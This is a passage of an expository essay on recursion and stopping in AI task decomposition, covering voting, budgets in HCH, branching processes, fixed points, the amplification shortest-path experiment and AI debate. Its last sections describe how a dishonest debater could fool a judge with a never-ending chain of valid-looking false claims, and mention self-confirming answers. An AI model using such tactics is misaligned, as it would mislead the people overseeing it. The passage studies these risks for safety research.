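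The best size for a claim also depends on the checker. In 2025, Yining Lu and colleagues measured how much information each claim contained and found that the usual ways of splitting often produced claims of the wrong size for a given checker. They trained a model to split claims using the checker's feedback, which raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. When to stop splitting therefore depends on the solver, as it does in any order by difficulty, although each split still reduces the number of facts in a claim.

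### Accumulating errors and voting

If a task has n steps and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task is right with probability p<sup>n</sup>. A model that gets 99.8 per cent of steps right makes a mistake about once every 500 steps, so it would almost certainly fail at a task with a million steps.

Voting can change this. Suppose a model repeats each step until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If there is only one tempting wrong answer and the votes are independent, the chance that the right one wins is

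P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

With p at 99.8 per cent and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 124 million steps, so the chance of getting a million steps right is about 99 per cent. Requiring a lead of four votes would allow about 500 times as many steps with the same reliability.

In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced a single move, and the system accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to contain mistakes. It finished the puzzle without an error.

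This is an impressive result about reliability, but the model didn't have to find the decomposition, because the researchers had already divided the task into single moves and given the model a strategy for choosing each one. The number of moves left is also a perfect rank.

The same calculation suggests that voting could make the model much more reliable on the 90-word lists. If an answer had to lead by three votes to be accepted, accuracy would rise from 90 to 99.9 per cent on a unit problem and from 81 to 98.7 per cent on a merge. The chance of getting all eight pieces and seven merges right would rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a model that misreads a word once is likely to misread it again.

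When a model is usually wrong, voting makes things worse. If it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right answer to 23 per cent. Votes are also hard to count on open-ended questions, where two good answers may share few words and there may be more than one sensible next step. Nor can voting restore context that a subquestion has lost. If the subquestion about the skater leaves out the skater's arms, a model could answer a hundred times that angular momentum is proportional to speed without taking the arms into account.

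## Stopping and settling answers without an order

Recursive systems can stop without any sense of which questions are smaller, as Ought's tutorial program does by counting down levels.

### Budgets

To set a budget, pair each question with a whole number and require the number to fall with every subquestion. The pairs have a well-founded order whatever the questions say, because only the number has to get smaller. Hugh can even pass a question on unchanged, since "Should we move house?" with three levels left counts as larger than "Should we move house?" with two. (Rounds of reflective equilibrium work in the same way.)

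A budget prevents endless descent, and a supervisor can check it easily. The solver can ask any helpful subquestion while some budget is left, and the budget limits the total work if it also limits the number of queries. But the last questions may still be hard, and the solver must answer them without help when the budget reaches 0.

Christiano's guess about ten levels of people, each with a day and ten queries, depends heavily on the bottom level. The levels grow tenfold from one person to a billion, so nine out of ten of the 1,111,111,111 people are at the bottom and have nobody to ask. The tree can get to general relativity only if those people receive questions they can answer alone in a day, and the limits on time and queries don't ensure that.

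The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example in which a bigger budget doesn't help. One copy of a person is asked "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3. It asks a second copy "What is 2 × 100?" with a budget of 2, and the second asks a third "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 1. The third has to guess and says 150, and the other two pass that answer back. If an unaided copy would guess 150 for either question, a budget of 3,000 leads to the same wrong answer. So an answer can stay the same as the budget grows and still be wrong.

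It would help if the last copy admitted when it didn't know the answer. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the decomposer H answered "?" whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. In Shah's example, the copies would pass a "?" up to the top, and the person there would at least know that the decomposition had failed. For this to work, though, the copies would have to recognise when they were guessing.

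A budget can also limit the total number of questions instead of the depth. Three levels with ten queries each allow 111 questions, spread evenly over the branches. With a shared total of 111, a decomposer could give 90 to one hard subquestion and 1 to each of twenty easy ones. This is more flexible, but the decomposer has to guess in advance which subquestions are hard.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, modelled HCH using both kinds of limit. The model uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Demski's bounded version limits the size of the tree of calls and how long each program may run, just as HCH might give each person an hour.

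The limits must apply to the whole chain of calls, not just to each call separately. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* shows why with a program that receives a number n and must finish in a number of steps polynomial in n. The program simulates a much slower program for n steps. If the slower program hasn't finished, the first program queries the oracle for what it would itself print if it received a number exponentially larger than n, such as 2<sup>n</sup>. Writing 2<sup>n</sup> in binary takes only about n steps, so every call keeps to its own limit. But starting from 10, the numbers grow to 1,024 and then to one with 309 digits, and the chain can simulate any program that halts.

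The proposed repair sets a cap at the start that applies to every later call. This stops the numbers from growing, but they don't have to fall, so a finite group of programs can still call each other in a circle. The oracle's answers about these programs then have to be consistent with each other.

### Letting chance end the recursion

A decomposition can also end by chance, even without a depth limit. Suppose a decomposer independently splits each question into three with probability p and otherwise answers it directly. This is a branching process, a model Francis Galton and Henry Watson used in the 1870s to study whether family names would die out.

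Let N be the expected number of questions in the tree. The original question counts as one. With probability p, it also has three subquestions, each of which starts a tree of the same kind. So N = 1 + 3pN, and if 3p is below 1, this gives

N = 1 / (1 − 3p)

At p = 0.3, the average question has 0.9 subquestions and the average tree has 10 questions. But tree size varies widely. Seven in ten trees have only one question, and the standard deviation is about 43 questions.

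At p = 0.4, a question has 1.2 subquestions on average, and the tree may never end. Let q be the probability that it does. Either the decomposer answers the original question directly, or it splits the question and all three of the new trees end, so

q = 0.6 + 0.4q<sup>3</sup>

One solution is q = 1, from which Watson wrongly concluded that every family name must die out. The other solution between 0 and 1 is (√7 − 1)/2, or about 0.82, and it is the correct one here. The probability that the tree ends within one level is 0.6, within two levels 0.686, and within three levels 0.729. Putting each value into the right-hand side of the equation gives the next, and the values climb towards 0.82 without passing it. This decomposer therefore has about an 18 per cent chance of never finishing. At exactly p = 1/3, the tree is certain to end, but its expected size is infinite.

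A supervisor could estimate the average number of subquestions per question from past decompositions, but must include those that never finished. In a finished tree with n questions, every question except the first is a subquestion of exactly one other, so the average is (n − 1)/n, which is always below 1. The trees that finish at p = 0.4 have only about 5.3 questions on average, compared with 10 at p = 0.3, because trees that grow large at p = 0.4 seldom finish. Someone who looked only at finished trees would therefore pick the decomposer with p = 0.4, even though it is more likely to run forever.

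Real questions also differ in how likely they are to split, and a ranking supermartingale can account for this. It is a quantity that never goes below 0 and falls by at least a fixed amount ε on average at each step until the process stops. If it starts at V, the process takes at most V/ε steps on average. Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced the method in 2013 for programs that make random choices, much as Floyd had used decreasing quantities for ordinary programs.

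For the decomposer with p = 0.3, the quantity can be the number of questions on the to-do list. Each step removes one question and, with probability 0.3, adds three, so the list shrinks by 0.1 questions per step on average. The list starts with one question, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/0.1, or 10, as before.

Now suppose that easy questions never split, while a hard question has an even chance of splitting into one hard question and two easy ones. If each easy question counts as 1 and each hard question as 4, answering an easy question lowers the total by 1. Dealing with a hard question always removes 4 and half the time adds 6, so it also lowers the total by 1 on average. A hard question therefore leads to a tree of at most four questions on average, even though it has an average of 1.5 direct subquestions.

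This kind of order only has to hold on average, so a decomposer may sometimes ask a subquestion as hard as its parent. But the supervisor needs to know the probabilities, and those for ordinary questions may be inaccurate for an unusual one. For example, a strange question in physics may lead to another strange question, then another. If a coin toss decides when to stop, the last question may also be too hard to answer directly, as it may be with a budget.

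### Circular questions with several answers or none

We can look for a fixed point, a set of answers that are consistent with each other, instead of cutting a loop short. Any answer is consistent if Hugh passes every question on and repeats the reply, but no answer is consistent if he asks whether the answer is yes and then says the opposite.

Circular questions also come up outside thought experiments. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an AI system that only makes predictions. If it predicts that prices will fall, people sell, and prices do fall. A prediction that they will rise could come true in the same way. We might want the system to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but then we would have to give it good values, which people hoped to avoid by building a system that only answers questions.

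The same worry applies to HCH. Besides the answer that brainwashes everyone who reads it, cousin_it suggested that HCH might be convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy could believe this because the copy below does, and the belief that the proof can't be communicated would explain why no copy ever sees one. Evan Hubinger pointed out that whatever process selects the fixed point could strongly affect the final answer.

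A budget removes this freedom, because the unaided answers at the bottom determine all the answers above them. Iterated amplification also starts with answers that H gives without useful help, so a self-confirming answer would have to arise before it could spread. That makes such answers less likely, but a trained model could still learn one through a mistake that people fail to notice.

Allowing probabilities as answers solves the problem of having no consistent answer. If Hugh learns that the machine says yes with probability P, and he says yes with probability 1 − P, then P = 1/2 is consistent. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution whenever a continuous rule turns one list of probabilities into another. *Bounded oracle induction* points out that reflective oracles rely on Kakutani's more general theorem, which also covers rules with sudden jumps.

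Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program is more likely to print yes than no, then prints the opposite of the reply. If the oracle always gives the same reply, that reply is wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when both outcomes are equally likely. If it says yes half the time, the program also prints yes half the time, so the random reply is allowed. These theorems guarantee that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. When Hugh passes the question on, for example, every probability from 0 to 1 is still consistent.

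### Accepting only supported answers

Another method accepts a yes only if something outside the loop supports it. Suppose towns A and B have roads only to each other. You can reach a third town, C, from A only if you can reach it from B, and vice versa. These conditions are consistent with both answers being yes or both being no, but nothing outside the loop supports a yes, so the method rejects it.

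We can choose between them by assuming at first that every answer is no. We then change an answer to yes when the rules and the current answers require it, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is called the least fixed point. Here nothing changes, so both answers stay no, which is right. If somebody builds a road from B to C, the answer for B becomes yes in the first round and the answer for A in the second. The round in which an answer becomes yes is its rank, so every yes has a well-founded justification even though the rules are circular.

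The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a least fixed point if the rules are monotone, meaning that an extra yes to one question never turns another yes into a no. Curzi and Melgaard (2025), in *Cyclic Proof Theory of Positive Inductive Definitions*, use the theorem to study circular proofs. Such a proof may rely on the statement it is proving, provided that every endless path through the proof keeps making progress in a precise sense. This condition excludes "A because B, and B because A". It also rules out false conclusions, because one would require an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist. Curzi and Melgaard show that in their system, circular proofs establish the same arithmetical theorems as ordinary proofs by induction. Checking whether a circular proof meets the condition is PSPACE-complete in general.

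Rules that contain "not" may have no least fixed point. In a game where a player who can't move loses, a position is winning if it has a move to a position that isn't. If positions A and B each allow only a move to the other, A is winning exactly when B isn't, so either could be the winning one.

Logic programming, in which programs consist of facts and rules, handles such cases with a method called well-founded semantics. Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf developed it in the late 1980s. The method settles every answer that the rules force, rejects any yes supported only by circular reasoning, and marks the rest as undefined.

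| Rules | Consistent answers | Well-founded semantics |
|---|---|---|
| A is yes exactly when B is yes | Both yes, or both no | Both no |
| A is yes exactly when B is no | A yes and B no, or A no and B yes | Both undefined |
| A is yes exactly when A is no | None | Undefined |

(In the first two rows, B has the same rule with A and B swapped.)

In the game, suppose B also allows a move to a third position, C, which has no moves. C is losing, so B is winning. A allows only a move to B, so A is losing. We can settle both A and B, even though they form a loop, because the answer for C doesn't depend on either of them.

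For a decomposer, "undefined" is more useful than an arbitrary yes or no because it shows where it needs more evidence. But the method still depends on how people phrase the questions. Suppose we ask whether A is cut off from C, instead of whether you can reach C from A. With no road to C, A is cut off exactly when B is. Neither yes answer has support, so the method rejects both and wrongly concludes that neither town is cut off. Somebody therefore has to decide which answer needs support. The computation also needs a finite list of questions, so it can't handle the child who keeps asking why, since each answer brings a new question.

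### Making distant answers count for less

Discounting can guarantee exactly one answer. Suppose you want to score how far to trust Ann and Ben, from 0 to 1, and each of them vouches for the other. Your own evidence gives Ann 0.8 and Ben 0.4. If each score is simply the score of the person vouching, any two equal scores are consistent. If each score is instead half your own evidence and half the other person's score, then

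Ann = 0.4 + 0.5 × Ben

Ben = 0.2 + 0.5 × Ann

The only solution is about 0.67 for Ann and 0.53 for Ben. You can find it by starting from any guesses and applying the two formulas repeatedly. Each round at least halves the largest error, so ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size.

This is an example of Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a process multiplies the distance between any two lists of numbers by at most some fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the process from any starting list leads there. Google's original method for ranking web pages works this way. A page is important if important pages link to it, which is circular, but the usual version multiplies the importance passed through links by 0.85, so the theorem applies.

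Discounting is closely related to stopping at random. Suppose you toss a coin at each level. On heads, you stop and use your own evidence about the current person, and on tails, you move on to the person vouching for them. The average result is exactly the discounted score.

However, the solution depends on the discount. Raising the weight on the other person's score from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers Ann's score to about 0.61 and raises Ben's to 0.59. With a weight of one half, a fact ten levels down affects the answer by less than 0.1 per cent of its size. That may be right for recommendations, but a proof with a false lemma ten levels down is still wrong. Answers in ordinary language also have no obvious distance between them, so it is hard to tell whether a decomposer brings them closer together.

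### HCH and logical induction

Answers can be consistent but wrong, so it helps to correct them when the facts become known. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a market in which programs called traders bet on the statements, and sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits from a limited risk.

Demski compared HCH with a version of this market in which the traders are strategies for answering questions. Traders can consult the market's answers, so each day's prices are a fixed point, like the answers in HCH. But the market gets feedback on some questions and gives more weight to the traders who did well, so it improves from day to day. HCH gives the conclusions one unchanging person would reach with enormous help, and consulting HCH about HCH adds nothing because the result is still HCH.

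The feedback could expose a self-confirming answer if the truth eventually came out. But Demski didn't know how to apply the method to a real person. A commenter also noted that trial and error improves whatever the feedback rewards, which may not be what you want. Feedback is also scarce for the tasks HCH was meant for, such as economic policy.

### How a model learned from a question that asks itself

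The shortest-path task in the 2018 amplification experiments combines a circular question with plenty of facts. The network has 64 points and 128 one-way connections. H can ask the model X for help and can also ask two primitive questions: whether x connects directly to y, and what a random neighbour of x is (a point that x connects to directly).

To find the distance from x to y, H follows these steps:

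1. Check whether x connects directly to y. If so, answer 1.
2. Ask X for the first point on the path from x to y, and call the reply z.
3. Check whether x connects directly to z. If not, answer "?".
4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, and answer with that number plus 1.

To find the first point on the path from x to y, H follows another list:

1. Ask X for the first point on the path from x to y, and call the reply z.
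2. Get a second candidate, w. At random, either ask X the same question again or ask for a random neighbour of x.
3. Check whether x connects directly to z and to w.
4. If it connects to neither, answer with a random neighbour of x. If it connects to only one, answer with that one.
5. If it connects to both, ask X how far each is from y, and answer with the closer one. (The published version has "from z" here, apparently a slip.)

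Run as an ordinary recursive program, the second list would never get past its first step. Training avoids this problem because X replies immediately, without following the list. H's new answer depends on an earlier version of X, and X then learns from that answer, so the round of training works as a rank. Christiano and colleagues used an average of recent versions of X, because early experiments suggested this made training more stable.

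The rounds explain why H always gets a reply, but not why the replies become correct. One reason they do is that H can answer the primitive questions without trusting X. H can tell when two points are directly connected, so X can learn those distances first. X also can't persuade H to take a connection that doesn't exist.

Adding 1 prevents circular answers from supporting each other. Suppose X says that the way from x to y starts with u, and that the way from u to y starts with x. Then each point's distance to y must be one more than the other's, which is impossible. In an arithmetical example from Shah that lacks this protection, a model could justify the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by its false claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify the second claim by the first.

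X could still settle on a route longer than necessary, and the random neighbours help to correct this. Suppose each point has two neighbours, only one of which is on a shortest path, and X initially picks the right neighbour half the time. Suppose X also gives the same reply when asked twice and compares distances correctly. When X is wrong, H tries a random neighbour half the time, and half of those tries find the right neighbour. So H corrects a quarter of X's mistakes in each round. If X learns perfectly from H, it will be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time after ten rounds.

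Christiano and colleagues compare their method with programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by repeatedly using search to improve on its own judgement. For AlphaZero, the rules of the game determined who won. The map has a similar role in the shortest-path task.

The distance questions also have a hidden order. If z is the first point after x on a shortest path to y, it is one step closer to y than x is, so the distance to y is a rank. But nobody can check this rank without knowing the distance, as in the 3x + 1 problem, where the answer to each question can serve as its rank.

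Real questions are rarely this easy to check. A city that asks a model how to reduce unemployment has no simple test for whether a proposal would work. It could compare the model's best proposal with a random alternative, but that comparison may be as hard as the original question. In a discussion with Shah, another commenter suggested that correctness would tend to "creep up" from simple cases if people trusted a partly trained model more on simple cases than on hard ones. The commenter admitted that this is less natural when it isn't clear which cases are simpler.

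### Stopping when the order of work stops mattering

A system could instead decide when to stop by tracking how its conclusions change. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system keep a record of its claims, contradictions and open questions, with a confidence level for each claim. The system alternates between expanding the record with new evidence and consolidating it by resolving contradictions and merging duplicates.

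Their order-gap measures whether it matters which comes first. If θ is the current record, P adds a piece of evidence and Q consolidates, the gap is

Ω = ‖Q(P(θ)) − P(Q(θ))‖

where the bars stand for the distance between the two resulting records. The system stops when the average of the last few gaps falls below a threshold. The idea is that if reading another document before or after tidying up gives the same result, more documents probably won't change much.

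Guha and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example instead of an experiment. The record has two numbers, confidence and uncertainty, which start at 0.2 and 0.8. Relevant evidence raises confidence, and consolidation lowers uncertainty. The threshold of 0.025 applies to the average of two gaps.

| Step | Relevance of the evidence | Confidence afterwards | Order-gap | Average of last two |
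|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.029 | |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

The system stops after the fourth item, and a fifth would have raised its confidence only to 0.73. But this success depends on the order of the evidence. If the fourth item came second, the first two gaps would be 0.029 and 0.019, averaging 0.024. The system would then stop with a confidence of 0.28, before reading either of the items that mattered. A higher bar for stopping or a longer average would help here, but a longer run of irrelevant documents could still make the system stop too early.

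Guha and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't guarantee that the system has reached the truth. Their main theorem states when the gap near a fixed point is a real signal rather than zero for purely algebraic reasons, but it doesn't bound the error in the answer. The gap also stays near zero if the system never finds the relevant evidence, so they suggest, as a partial safeguard, checking whether any of the available evidence bears on each open question. Their procedure still has a maximum number of steps. The order-gap can stop it before that limit but doesn't replace the limit.

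### Circular arguments in debate

An AI debate can also go on forever, because a debater may want the argument to go round in circles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules that prevent this. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and object to each other's arguments. Each debater can concede or challenge the objections. If any objections are still in dispute, the next round is about one of them, and a depth limit falls by 1. When the limit reaches 0, the judge decides the whole debate, mostly based on the last round.

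The judge can also read the earlier rounds, which makes circles easier to catch than in HCH. In Shah's example with 100 + 100, the third copy doesn't know that the first is working on the same question. In a debate, the opponent could point out the repetition. Having the earlier rounds doesn't help if the circle is longer than the debate, or if the argument never repeats itself.

Demski gave an example of an argument that never repeats a claim. A dishonest debater says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less than that. The debater then defends 2 + 3 = 6 by saying that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Every inference is valid, so the opponent can't find a faulty one. A judge who can add will reject the argument wherever it stops, but a judge who can't check the last claim may be fooled.

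One answer to this is the rule that Barnes and Christiano later adopted, which penalizes a debater for choosing where the debate goes next. It works if the judge doesn't trust any disputed claim until somebody has supported it. An honest debater can accept a few penalties because the argument soon reaches a claim that the judge can check, while a debater with an endless argument is penalized every time and never reaches such a claim. But if neither debater has an argument that ends in time, the judge learns only that both answers lack support.

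Shah showed that an honest debater who speaks first can always win an unlimited debate if their argument forms a finite tree that the judge can check and the opponent disputes one of its claims in each round. Each dispute moves the debate one level down the tree, until it reaches a claim that the judge can verify. Demski objected that a dishonest opponent would refuse to dispute a claim and would offer a separate, endless argument instead. Shah proposed exploring both arguments in parallel, which at most doubles the work. The proof still needs a finite tree, so the honest debater's argument must be well-founded, though the dishonest debater's need not be.

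*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* tries to justify debate without showing that it approximates HCH, and proposes different payoffs. A debater whose argument is refuted loses 2 points, while the opponent gains only 1. These payoffs are meant to make a debater with no honest reply left concede instead of lying, because an exposed lie loses more points than a successful one gains.

Shah replied that if every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing refutation, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski agreed and thought it safest to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything. The remaining hope was that honest refutations are easier to find than dishonest ones. Training might then favour honesty for a while, but the advantage could disappear as the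 debaters became more capable.
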